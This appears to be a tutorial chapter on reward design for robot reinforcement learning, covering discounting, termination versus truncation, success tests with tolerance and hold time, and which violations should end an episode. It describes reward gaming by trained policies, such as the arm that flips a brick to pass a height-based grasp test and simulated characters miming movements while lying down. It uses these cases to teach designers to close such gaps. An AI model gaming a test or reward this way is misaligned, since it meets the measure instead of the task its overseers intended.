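# Reward design for robot learning: success conditions, terminal failures and safety constraints

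## Episodes, returns and the ways a robot's task can end

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, fly and handle objects without specifying the individual movements, often in simulation before they try the result on hardware. The drawback is that training favours whatever behaviour collects the most reward, whether or not the engineer intended it.

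Reward design means choosing those numbers. For a robot, it also includes deciding when an attempt is over. An attempt yields no more reward once it ends, so the stopping rules help determine which behaviour earns the most reward.

### An arm and a cube

Suppose a robot arm has to place a 4 cm cube within 2 cm of a marked spot on a table. A controller reads the sensors and chooses a movement ten times a second. The arm must keep its contact force below a fixed limit, and an attempt may last at most 200 steps, or 20 seconds.

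The *state* is everything that affects what happens next: joint angles and speeds, the cube's position, whether the gripper holds it, and how hard the fingers press. An *action* is a choice the controller makes, such as a small displacement of the gripper. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action based on the state, and training changes the policy. Each action is followed by a reward, which is a single number. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an ending.

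The arm is invented, but its task closely resembles PickCube, from the robot manipulation simulator ManiSkill. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* defines a task in which an arm must bring a cube to within 2.5 cm of a goal position and then hold still, with a limit of 50 steps. *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube_cfgs* gives the cube a half-width of 2 cm, the same as the cube here. PickCube tests for success but not for failure, and the invented arm adds a force limit.

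### Return and value

A policy that grabbed the largest immediate reward at every step would often do badly, since reaching for the cube earns nothing until the cube is in place. The learner therefore maximises the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given step on, with later rewards weighted less. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay:

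$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

For the arm, $\gamma$ is 0.99. Suppose the only reward is +1 on the step that achieves success, and the arm succeeds on its 60th step, six seconds in. The reward comes 59 steps after the first step, so the return from the start is $0.99^{59}$, or about 0.55. Success on the last permitted step, at 20 seconds, would return about 0.14, and an attempt that never succeeds returns 0. Discounting therefore makes a placement that takes six seconds worth about four times one that takes 20 seconds, even though the designer included no reward for speed.

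The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the discount factor as an assumption that every step has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of being the last. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that probability is one in a hundred, so the arm plans as if the episode would last about 100 steps, or ten seconds. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the horizon would shrink to two seconds, and the reward for a placement on the 60th step would be discounted to about 0.05 at the start.

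The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. If the arm's current policy succeeds in seven attempts out of ten, always on the 60th step, and otherwise earns nothing, the starting state has a value of 0.7 × 0.55, or about 0.39. A learner has to estimate this value.

One way to train a value function is to wait until the episode ends and use the actual return. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) does this while training a large vision-and-language robot model on its own attempts at tasks such as folding. Its value function predicts from camera images how many steps remain until success. In one plotted folding episode, the estimated value rises as the work advances and drops where the robot makes a mistake. The developers call the method simple and highly reliable, but grant that a more classic estimator could in principle do better.

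The more classic approach does not wait. After every step it uses the estimated value of the next state in place of the rewards not yet seen, a trick known as *bootstrapping*. If the arm moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and earns $r$, the learner nudges its estimate $V(s)$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

$\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate toward the target. Say the arm holds the cube above the mark, in a state with an estimated value of 0.80, then moves to a state with an estimate of 0.85 and receives no reward. The target is 0.99 × 0.85, or 0.8415. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the old estimate rises from 0.80 to about 0.804.

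Under this rule, a success is slow to affect the estimates for earlier states. If all estimates start at zero and the learner keeps them in a simple table, the first successful episode changes only the entry for the state just before the end. The next success can change the entry one state further back. This is one reason designers usually supplement the +1 for success with *shaping rewards*, extra rewards meant to guide learning. One kind, built on a score for states called a potential function, does not change which behaviour is best.

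### Why an ending is a reward decision

The update requires a value for $V(s')$ even on the step that completes the task, when there is no next state to look up. Formally, the robot enters a *terminal state*, which it never leaves, whatever it does, and in which every reward is zero. The value of this state is therefore zero and doesn't have to be estimated, so the target for the arm's final step is the +1 reward alone.

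Assigning zero to an ending is neutral only if the robot would have earned a total of zero by continuing. If it would have earned a further 0.4, ending the episode loses that 0.4. If it faced thirty more steps at −1 each, ending the episode avoids those penalties.

Constant bonuses show the effect most clearly. In a task that never ends, adding 0.1 to every reward raises the return of every policy by 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, so their ranking doesn't change. In a task that can end, the robot collects the bonus only while it is still running, so the change favours policies that keep it running longer. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove an exact version of this for their own setting: a constant added to every reward contributes only a term proportional to the probability of survival.

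Giving terminal states zero reward caused problems in imitation learning, where an algorithm learns the reward by comparing the robot's behaviour with an expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that several well-known algorithms of the time did this, often unintentionally. In their toy task, which has two ordinary states and a goal, the expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Under one popular form of learned reward, which is always positive, the first move earns about 0.3, the move into the goal about 0.48, and a step back from the second state to the first close to nothing. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route returns about 0.77. A route that steps back once and repeats the first move before going to the goal returns about 1.06, so the learner does better by delaying than by copying the expert.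 A form of reward that was always negative pushed the robot to finish early, even where the real task rewarded staying upright. Their remedy was to learn a reward for the terminal state too, instead of assuming it was zero.

A hand-written reward is open to the same fault, and there the designer has no learned correction to fall back on.

### Four endings

An attempt by the arm can end because it succeeded, it failed, time ran out, or a person stopped it. A *success condition* is a test on states that is met when the task is done. A *failure condition* is a test that is met when something unacceptable happens, such as a contact force above the limit. A failure condition that also ends the episode for the learner is a *terminal failure*.

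Software divides these endings into two kinds. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the conventions of a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning. In this interface, *termination* depends on the state the robot has reached, typically success or failure, and the learner sets the value of anything after it to zero. *Truncation* is a time cutoff on an episode that could have continued, so the learner keeps using the estimated value of the last state. Confusing the two teaches the learner wrong values. In the robot-learning library mjlab, each ending condition counts as a terminal failure unless the designer sets a flag that makes it a truncation, according to the library's *Terminations*.

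Some events could count as either termination or truncation. The Farama Foundation's tutorial *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot falling down under termination and a robot going out of bounds under truncation. But an arm that swings outside its workspace might only have left the region the simulator models, or it might be about to hit somebody, so the designer has to specify which is the case.

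A human stop is harder to classify, because the robot's state may not show the reason for it. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) recommend bootstrapping whenever the cause of an ending lies outside the environment. This recommendation fits when a technician stops the arm to go to lunch, but it fits less well when the technician has just seen the gripper close on a cable.

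### Task over, scene reset, reward cut off

Much of the confusion about endings comes from the phrase "the episode is done", which can refer to three separate events. The task may be over, because the cube is on its mark or the force limit has been exceeded. The simulator may reset the arm and the cube to a starting position. The learner may stop counting reward. In simulation, a success usually triggers all three at once, which makes them look like one event.

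| What ends the attempt | Is the task over? | Does the scene go back to a start? | Does later reward still count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube placed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Force limit broken, as a terminal failure | Yes | Yes | No |
| 200 steps used up | No | Yes | Yes, through the estimated value of the last state |
| A person presses stop | Not necessarily | Usually, by hand | Depends on the reason for the stop |

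The third row applies only if the 20-second limit exists just to keep training moving. If the task itself requires the cube to be down within 20 seconds, for example because a conveyor belt moves on, then running out of time is a termination, and the state has to include the remaining time.

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, separates the reset from the cut-off by dropping the special terminal state and letting the discount factor vary from one transition to the next. In a chain of three states, for example, moving right from the last state takes the agent back to the first through an ordinary transition with a discount of zero. The product of discounts in the return is zero from then on, so later rewards don't count, even though the world continues without a break. A designer can therefore change the world's transitions and the point where the return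 is cut off independently.

Milosevic and colleagues use what they call virtual termination, in which breaking a limit stops the reward but the simulator and controller keep running. An arm under this rule could press too hard, earn no further reward, and still finish the placement, which would give the learner data about what happens after the violation.

The distinction goes all the way down to the code. *rl-triton* (2026), a library that speeds up the calculation of returns on graphics processors, handles each boundary with two operations. One stops credit from leaking out of one episode into the next one stored in the same block of data, and it applies to terminations and truncations alike. The other supplies the value of the next state, which is zero after a termination and an estimate after a truncation. In the one-step update, the second operation amounts to a single switch:

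$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\,(1 - \text{terminated})\,V(s')$$

### One number per step and one ending rule

The designer of the arm wants the cube to end up on the mark, the arm not to press too hard, and training not to take a year. The learner takes only a numerical reward at each step and a rule for when the episode ends, so the designer has to express every goal using the reward and that rule.

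Recent robot systems differ in how they end and reward episodes. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) ends an episode on success or at a time limit and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so a robot that fails by breaking something gets the same reward as one that runs out of time. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* gives −1 for every step before the last, 0 for a successful last step, and a large negative constant for a failed one. A success on the 60th step then scores −59 without discounting, and the size of the constant determines how much worse a failure is than a slow success. *LM-X* (2026) uses the same form, with a penalty for each step until completion and an extra penalty for failed episodes. PickCube also rewards progress within the episode. Its reward increases as the gripper nears the cube, when it grasps the cube, as the held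 cube nears the goal, and as the robot slows down once the cube is there. Any step that meets the success condition gets a flat 5, and no part of the reward depends on force.

Writing such rules by hand for every task is slow. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) review 114 methods that use large pretrained models as judges instead. Designers must still turn a model's output into a reward or a stopping rule, and the review's authors stress that the same score has to meet different requirements for shaping a policy than for deciding when to stop.

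The "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal, with one number per step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that a set of preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. It also discusses Pitis's argument that a fixed discount factor cannot express every preference a reasonable person might have, and that the discount should be free to depend on the state and the action. Termination is the extreme case, where the discount falls to zero. On that view, the stopping rule expresses what the designer wants as much as the +1 does. For the arm, both depend on a test, not yet written, that decides whether the cube is on its mark.

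## Writing the success condition: tolerance, stability and hold time

The obvious test for the cube checks only its position, so the arm can pass without placing it. The simulator or a tracking camera reports the centre of the cube, and the attempt succeeds if that point is within 2 cm of the mark, measured along the table. The arm can meet this condition by holding the cube in the air above the mark, pinning it to the table and never letting go, or flicking it so that it slides across the mark and off the far edge. Any of these would earn the +1, and because of discounting, the quickest would earn the most.

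A better test checks that the robot has put the cube down. The cube must lie flat and still on the table, the fingers must have let go and backed away, the arm must have stopped, and the other objects on the table must be where they were before. All of these conditions must hold for some time.

*MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these clauses in a simulated benchmark that checks whether robots follow changed instructions. A placement counts only if the object is in the right location, in contact with its support or container, and released by the gripper. The object must also be moving slower than 0.08 m/s and rotating slower than 1 radian per second.

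Opening the gripper does not always release the object. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra control a pair of arms in 16 household tasks, each with real and matching simulated versions. In one task, the arms nest one paper cup inside another. Under the rules, the cup does not count as released if the open gripper still traps it, and the upper cup must stay up on its own after the gripper withdraws. The cube needs the same rule, because fingers that open by only a millimetre may still be propping it up.

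ManiSkill's PickCube also requires the arm to be still. For a placed cube, this prevents a success from counting while the gripper is swinging and might knock the cube away.

### Choosing the thresholds

A tolerance should come from whatever happens to the cube next. Suppose a second gripper, with fingers that open 9.2 cm, comes down over the mark to collect it. Each finger is then 4.6 cm from the mark. A cube that sits squarely between the fingers takes up 2 cm on each side. A cube turned by an angle $\theta$ takes up more, because its corners stick out, and any position error $e$ uses the same clearance. The cube fits, with all lengths in centimetres, if

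$$e + 2(\cos\theta + \sin\theta) \le 4.6$$

With a position error of 2 cm, the cube can be turned by almost 22 degrees and still have enough room. The angle is measured from the nearest square-on position, since a plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn. A cube with a label on top would need a stricter test. A designer who does not want to control the angle could drop the angle condition and tighten the position tolerance to 1.7 cm, which leaves enough room at any angle.

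Sensor noise limits how small a threshold can be. Suppose the tracker's error in each horizontal direction has a standard deviation of 2 mm and is independent between readings. The designer wants the cube to be moving slower than 2 cm/s and estimates its speed from consecutive readings, a tenth of a second apart. Noise alone then produces an apparent speed above 2 cm/s in about 78% of steps, so a motionless cube usually fails the test. Comparing readings half a second apart reduces this to about 0.2%. The clause then becomes "the cube has moved less than 1 cm in the last five steps".

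Delay in measuring an object's position also matters. For *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) recorded data on the TriFinger, a three-fingered robot that pushes or lifts a 6.5 cm cube. Its camera system updates the cube's position ten times a second, and each update arrives 100 to 200 milliseconds after the cameras took the images. A cube sliding at 10 cm/s travels 1 to 2 cm in that time, so the delay alone could cause an error as large as a 2 cm tolerance. The delay causes no error once the cube is at rest, which is another reason for the success condition to require rest.

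The robot must also be able to meet the threshold. Goswami, Bar and colleagues (2025) planned the movements of a simulated arm with a four-fingered hand in *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos*. Their tests allowed an average error across the fingertips and wrist of 15 cm for reaching, and an error of 10 cm for placing. Even so, 24% of the reaching attempts got near the target and then failed because of small inaccuracies in the last few centimetres. Such wide tolerances can be useful for comparing methods on a hard problem, but a cube 10 cm from its mark would be no use to the second gripper. Loosening the test would only hide that the robot can't meet the tolerance the task needs.

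### Passing through the goal

Even with a suitable tolerance, a success test that checks only one instant can accept behaviour that doesn't fit the task. A cube sliding at 30 cm/s crosses a circle of 2 cm radius in about 0.13 seconds. At ten decisions a second, the cube is inside the circle on at least one step, and a test that accepts success at any time counts that step as a success.

The TriFinger data show how much this matters on real hardware. Gürtler and colleagues set a tolerance of 2 cm for the cube's position and, when lifting, 22 degrees for its orientation. *Momentary success* means that the cube is within tolerance at a single time step, *transient success* means that this happens at least once in an episode, and *success* means that the cube is within tolerance at the end of the episode. They also report the share of all time steps with momentary success.

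The policies were trained in simulation. Some data sets contain only attempts by an expert policy, while in others half the attempts come from the expert and half from a weaker policy with noise added to its actions.

| Task and data | At any time | At the end | Share of time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, real robot, expert | 98% | 92% | 78% |
| Push, real robot, expert and weak | 72% | 51% | 43% |
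| Lift, real robot, expert | 87% | 67% | 52% |
| Lift, simulation, expert | 97% | 87% | 77% |
| Lift, simulation, expert and weak | 93% | 50% | 44% |

On the real robot, the expert brought the cube to its goal pose in 87% of lifting episodes, but the cube was there at the end of only 67%. Dropping the cube was one of the main problems. Gürtler and colleagues attribute the drops partly to vibrating fingers and noisy position estimates, and found that smoothing the robot's actions reduced them.

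Half of the data in the last row of the table comes from an expert policy and half from a weak one. The benchmark also provides the expert half on its own, with success rates of 98% at any time and 88% at the end. By subtraction, the weak policy reached the goal at some point in about 88% of its attempts and was there at the end in about 12%. Counting success at any time would make the two policies look fairly similar, although the weak one rarely ends at the goal.

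The share of time steps spent within tolerance mixes reliability with speed. If the hypothetical arm places the cube on its 60th step and leaves it there, the cube is within tolerance for about 70% of a 200-step episode. A slower but equally reliable arm would score lower.

The tolerance can change which policy looks better. After training on the mixed lifting data from the real robot, the learning algorithm IQL collected more total reward than another algorithm, CRR (827 against 633). The reward grew as the cube neared its goal pose. But IQL succeeded in only 11% of attempts, compared with 17% for CRR. IQL often brought the cube close to the goal pose but not within tolerance. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the ranking by success rate is uncertain, but a wider tolerance could easily have reversed it.

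### How long the cube has to stay

Checking for success only at the end of the episode works well for evaluation, because a robot is unlikely to be within tolerance at that moment unless it can stay there. It works less well as a source of reward, because finishing sooner doesn't increase the return. If the arm receives its +1 on step 200 however early it finishes, placements after 6 seconds and after 20 seconds both return about 0.14.

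A hold clause avoids this by requiring all the other clauses to stay true for a set number of consecutive steps. Goswami and colleagues use ten steps, or about one second. With a ten-step hold, an arm that puts the cube down on its 60th step succeeds on the 69th, and its return is about 0.50 instead of 0.55. Whether success should also end the episode depends on the per-step reward.

Requiring the cube to hold its position for a second already limits its speed. The tolerance circle is 4 cm across and ten readings span 0.9 seconds. A cube moving steadily in a straight line must therefore be slower than about 4.4 cm/s to stay inside, so the flicked cube fails the condition.

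Li and colleagues instead record a success at the first step on which every clause is true, and rely on the speed limits to exclude moving objects. This is simpler, but an object can meet a speed limit at one instant without being at rest. A cup rocking on its base, for example, is briefly motionless each time it changes direction. In one simulated trial of the cup-nesting task, the cups toppled after the gripper released them, and a test at the moment of release could have missed this.

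Noise can make a hold clause stricter than it looks. With the 2 mm tracker, a cube 1.8 cm from the mark reads as within tolerance about 84% of the time, but the chance of ten such readings in a row is only about 18%. At 1.5 cm, the chance of ten in a row is about 94%. This is mostly harmless, since it favours placing the cube near the middle of the mark. A test that needs only one good reading is too lenient. A cube 2.2 cm from the mark, which ought to fail, has about a 97% chance of passing within 20 steps.

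The state also needs to include the number of steps the cube has already been in place. Without that count, the learner can't distinguish a cube that has just come to rest from one that is a step away from success, even though the reward is nearer in the second case. For a hold of ten steps, the difference in value is less than 10%, so leaving out the count does little harm, but it would matter much more for a hold of 100 steps.

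### When success never happens

A strict test can also hinder learning, because a learner that never succeeds never receives the reward. Suppose an untrained arm drops the cube at random within a 40 cm square around the mark. With a tolerance of 2 cm, about one drop in 127 lands close enough. With a tolerance of 0.5 cm, about one in 2,000 does, and the cube still has to meet the other clauses.

A tight tolerance can also make a capable robot fail. In another task from Yu and colleagues, an arm lines up a charger's prongs with the holes of a socket. Human judges watched the real trials, which stopped once the alignment looked adequate, and all three succeeded. The simulator checked the same criterion against a fixed geometric tolerance. One trial in three failed there, after the model kept correcting the alignment until it ran out of calls. So the difference in scores came at least partly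 from how success was measured.

One remedy is to start with a loose tolerance and tighten it during training. At 6 cm, about one random drop in 14 would count as a success. The designer could reduce the tolerance by 1 cm each time the arm succeeds in, say, 80 of its last 100 attempts, and stop at 2 cm. This should help when the arm already picks up and releases the cube but puts it in the wrong place, because some near misses then count as successes at each stage.

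Loosening only the position clause is safest. If the early stages also drop the clauses about rest and release, the arm may learn to throw the cube and have to unlearn that later. Tightening the tolerance also changes the reward, so value estimates from earlier stages will be too high. Algorithms that reuse stored experience need to recompute the old rewards, or a placement 5 cm from the mark will keep the +1 it earned under the looser rule. Final scores should always use the final tolerance.

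Loosening the tolerance does little for a robot that never comes close to succeeding. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. When rewarded only for the finished stack, the arm made no progress. It had to grasp a brick, lift it and line it up before precision mattered, and random movements almost never got that far. Starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper did not solve the problem either.

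Training succeeded when each episode started at a random point along the successful runs of an existing controller. From there the arm sometimes reached the finished stack, and it learned the whole task in every training run within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. The success test stayed the same throughout, which is an advantage over loosening the tolerance, but the method requires a controller or a human demonstrator that can already do at least part of the task.

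### Conditions on the whole attempt

Some requirements concern what happens during the task, not just how it ends. One household task in LLM4Robot-Bench is to pull a partly open drawer out by another 5 cm and push it back to where it was. A test that checked only the drawer's final position would pass before the arm had moved. Another task is to lift a piece of jelly and put it back on its box without crushing it at any point.

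For this reason, *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines success as a function of the whole sequence of states and actions that returns 1 or 0. This is more general than a test on the current state, but the designer can turn it into one by adding the relevant history to the state, such as whether the drawer has been 5 cm further out. The step count for the hold clause is also history added to the state.

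*ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024), a simulated home benchmark, keeps a fuller record, turning each attempt into an ordered list of events such as contact, grasp, drop and excessive collision. The strictest success category for picking up an object requires a contact and a grasp, with no drop and a total collision force below 5,000 N. Shukla, Tao and Su used these categories to choose demonstrations for training other policies, and found that the choice biased the new policies toward the behaviour it favoured. Limiting total force is odd, though, because it treats 25 N for 200 steps the same as a single blow of 5,000 N. The invented arm's limit applies at every step, so it is enough to record whether the force has ever exceeded it.

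Rules about other objects also need the history, since the test depends on where those objects started. In ManipScope's tasks that involve moving an object, the target must travel more than 5 cm and further than any distractor (an object the robot was not supposed to move). The target must also be the first object to move more than 5 cm, and any landmark object must stay within 5 cm of its starting point.

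These rules address a common error. In eleven scenes where robots had to pick one object from several, they moved a distractor by more than 5 cm in 84.6% of the failed attempts. Two scenes have their own, looser rules, under which a robot can succeed even if it picks up a wrong object along with the right one.

The 5 cm threshold is wide enough to allow a light touch. In a separate set of trials, robots completed 21 attempts after first touching the wrong object, and in 15 of those the wrong object moved less than 5 cm. That threshold would be too loose for the hypothetical arm if the neighbouring objects are cubes still to be picked up from their own marks. A cube that started 1 cm from its mark can move only another 1 cm before the second gripper might miss it.

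The benchmarks' conditions for putting an object where it belongs differ so much that their success rates are not comparable:

| Source and task | Position | When it must be true | Release and other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gürtler and colleagues, lifting | 2 cm and 22 degrees | At the end of the episode | None; the fingers keep hold of the cube |
| Goswami and colleagues, placing | 10 cm | For 10 consecutive steps | No release clause |
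| Li and colleagues, placing | Varies by scene | At the first step that meets every clause | Release, contact with the support, low speed |
| Yu and colleagues, nesting cups | Inside the other cup, without strict centring | After the gripper has withdrawn | Release, stable nesting without help |

### The brick that turned over

Popov and colleagues also provide a well-known example of a missing clause. To help the arm learn, they gave it a smaller reward for grasping the first brick. They counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick", they wrote. During development, however, they found the arm flipping the brick over instead. They explain only that the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Later accounts usually place that point on the brick's underside.

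For example, suppose the test measures the height of a point on the bottom face of the 4 cm cube, which starts level with the table. If the arm rolls the cube upside down, that point ends up 4 cm above the table, so the cube passes a 3 cm test although it never left the table.

Measuring from the centre would fix the problem for a cube, because its centre is 2 cm above the table whichever face is down. It would not be reliable for a long brick, because the arm could raise the brick's centre by standing it on end. Requiring contact with the gripper wouldn't be enough either, since the fingers touch the brick while they turn it. Requiring that the object not touch the table excludes the trick for any shape. In practice, the designer can measure height from the object's current lowest point. ManipScope's lifting test comes close to this, requiring 6 cm of clearance and contact with the gripper.

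Popov and colleagues assumed that height implied a grasp, which was true of every movement they had in mind. A designer can look for such gaps by asking what else could make each clause of the success condition true.

### The full test for the cube

The test below applies this to the placement task, which requires contact with the table instead of forbidding it. The angle limit is 20 degrees, slightly less than the second gripper could tolerate. The gripper must be at least 5 cm away so that it cannot be propping up the cube. If the arm has pressed too hard, the clause on contact force rules out a later success, even if the episode has continued.

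```
at the start of an episode:
    steps_held = 0
    remember where every other object is

after each step:
    placed  = cube centre is within 2 cm of the mark, along the table
              and cube is touching the table
              and cube is tilted by less than 5 degrees
              and cube is turned less than 20 degrees from square
    at_rest = cube has moved less than 1 cm in the last 5 steps
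              and gripper is moving slower than 2 cm/s
    let_go  = no finger is touching the cube
              and gripper is at least 5 cm from the cube
    clean   = every other object is within 1 cm of where it started
              and contact force has stayed below the limit all episode

    if placed and at_rest and let_go and clean:
        steps_held = steps_held + 1
    else:
        steps_held = 0

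    success = (steps_held >= 10)
```

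## Writing the failure condition: which violations should end an episode

Under the success test for the cube, an attempt can no longer succeed once the arm has pressed too hard. The designer still has to decide whether to end the attempt at that point. Letting hopeless attempts continue fills the training data with steps that teach the arm little, but if every mishap ends the attempt, the arm never practises recovering from one.

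### Sorting unwanted events

The designer first lists everything they would not want the real robot to do, then asks whether the robot could still finish the task properly without help after each event. If the robot could not, because something has broken or fallen out of reach or somebody has been hurt, the event is irreversible and should end the episode.

When the robot can still finish the task, the designer asks whether the event would do harm if it lasted longer or happened often. A motor, for example, can briefly exceed its continuous torque rating but overheats if it does so for long. Such events are recoverable, so the episode continues and the designer assigns them a cost. Anything else, such as a jerky but harmless path, is a matter of style and deserves at most a small reward term.

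| Event | Can the arm put it right? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force above the limit | No, the cube may have cracked | End the episode |
| Cube falls off the table | No | End the episode |
| Cube slips and lands on the table | Yes, by picking it up again | Continue; the lost time is cost enough |
| Neighbouring cube moves 2 cm | Yes, by pushing it back | Continue; no success until it is back |
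| Motor torque too high for 0.3 seconds | Yes, by easing off | Continue at a cost; end if it persists |
| Jerky path | Nothing needs putting right | Small reward term, or ignore |

Most simulators don't model breakage. A simulated cube survives a force of 500 N, and the arm can still place it, so the failure condition has to end the episode when a force would cause damage in reality.

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to run, ending the episode for some violations and only penalizing others. An episode ended if the robot's body reached 10 m/s, turned at 5 radians per second or tilted by about 44 degrees, or if the robot collided with itself. Torques above 80% of their limit and joint positions beyond 90% of theirs only reduced the reward. Abrupt changes in the commands also incurred small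 penalties.

The same event can belong in different categories in different tasks. *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has 27 tasks for a simulated humanoid. In the walking task, the episode ends when the pelvis drops below 20 cm, but in the hurdle task a fall doesn't end it. In a third task, the robot walks through closely spaced poles. Touching a pole cuts the robot's reward to a tenth while the contact lasts, and the episode ends only if the pelvis drops below 60 cm.

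### The point of no return

A robot's failure can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that drives back and forth along a shelf. The robot fails when it hits the ground and breaks, but no command can save it once it has crossed the edge.

A *viable state* is one from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Every position on the shelf is viable, but no position in the air below it is. The *time to failure* is the longest that failure can be delayed once it has become unavoidable. For this robot, it is the time taken to fall from the edge to the ground.

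If the failure test checks only for contact with the ground, a falling robot keeps collecting reward until it lands. In the shelf example, a test at the edge of the shelf prevents this by ending the episode before the fall. The reward in that example is deliberately perverse, giving +1 per unit of time in the air and −1 on most of the shelf, but an ordinary reward for forward speed has a similar flaw, because a humanoid that dives forward moves fast until it lands.

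Testing for failure earlier also makes the penalty count for more, because it is discounted less. For example, a drone over a lake may have too little charge left to reach the shore and be certain to crash in 60 seconds. At ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a crash penalty of 100 is worth only 0.24 when the crash becomes unavoidable. Massiani and colleagues show that the penalty needed to deter failure can grow exponentially with the time to failure. If one state from which failure is unavoidable leads to another, they advise penalising the first.

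This matters less for the arm. Suppose it flicks the cube at 1 m/s towards the edge of the table, 10 cm away, and the gripper is too far off to catch it. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the cube needs 17 cm to stop, so it will go over the edge. If the table is 75 cm high, the cube hits the floor about half a second, or five steps, after the flick. Discounting over those five steps reduces the penalty by only 5%. The early test is still worth including because it takes one line of code and saves five useless steps.

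Designers seldom know exactly which states are viable, because that depends on what the best possible policy could do, and nobody has that policy before training. A test that triggers too early counts some states as failures even though a skilled robot could have recovered from them. The theory also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If random pushes can topple a robot from any posture, no state is safe forever, and the designer has to accept some risk. In practice, designers look for a measurable sign that comes soon after the point of no return, such as a large tilt, rather than waiting for the robot's head to hit the floor.

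### Keeping useless data out of training

Ending an episode early also changes the data the robot learns from. Suppose an untrained humanoid falls after one second of a 20-second episode. If the episode runs to its end, 19 of every 20 recorded steps show the robot on the floor. If it ends at the fall, the same number of steps covers 20 attempts at staying upright.

In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) tested how much ending episodes early helps. They trained simulated characters to copy recorded human movements, and ended an episode whenever a part such as the torso or head touched the ground. They repeated the training with every episode running for the full 20 seconds. The scores below run from 0, the lowest possible return, to 1, the highest.

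| Skill | With early endings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spinkick | 0.848 | 0.358 |

Peng and colleagues turned off early endings during scoring, so the gap in scores reflects what the characters had learned. Most of their figures come from a single training run, but the gap is large for the acrobatic skills. Some characters trained without early endings fell over and mimed the movement while lying on the ground.

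Ending an episode early keeps data collected on the floor out of training, but it also stops the character from earning reward there, and the experiment changed both at once. Milosevic and colleagues use a virtual termination that stops the reward while the simulation continues, which would be one way to separate the two effects.

The data-filter argument is still in use. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to justify ending episodes early when training simulated animals to copy real ones. An episode ends when the body strays too far from the recording in position, orientation or joint angles. It also ends when the simulator produces invalid numbers, a check that any simulated task needs.

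More recent results suggest that strict termination limits can reduce performance. *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (2026) compares four limits on how far a simulated body with muscles may stray from a recorded movement. Limits of 1 m and 10 m gave lower returns than 0.25 m and 0.5 m early in training, but higher returns after two billion steps. Total return is an imperfect measure because a looser limit can let an episode run longer and collect more reward. Even so, the 10 m limit, which is close to having none, did not prevent learning.

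Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar drawback with Atalante, a leg exoskeleton for people with disabilities. They trained a policy in simulation to keep the exoskeleton balanced when pushed. Training converged in about 30 million steps without the termination conditions they had added for safety, but could take 100 million with the full set. They kept these conditions because a policy trained without them would be dangerous on the real device.

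These results are consistent if ending episodes early speeds up learning mainly when it removes states from which the robot can't recover. Ending an episode when the robot could have continued makes the task harder and needs some other justification, such as the safety of a person strapped into the machine.

### Where the thresholds come from

The Atalante list is unusually informative because Duburcq and colleagues explain most of its entries. They chose the numbers by trial in simulation, except where they state another origin.

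| What ends the episode | Threshold | Reason or origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pelvis too low | Below 30 cm | Could frighten the user and people nearby |
| Pelvis tilted | 23 degrees sideways; 14 or 40 degrees front to back, depending on direction | Could frighten the user and people nearby |
| Feet too close together | 2 cm | A collision could hurt the patient or damage the robot |
| Joint hits its mechanical stop | Faster than 0.6 radians per second | Experiments on real hardware |
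| Drift within 20 seconds | 2 m or 3 m, depending on direction, or a quarter turn | Space is limited, and the user should rarely have to correct it |
| Posture away from the reference | For 4 seconds without a break | Allows large recovery movements but not a lasting odd pose |
| Motor power | 3 kW | Hardware capability and overheating |

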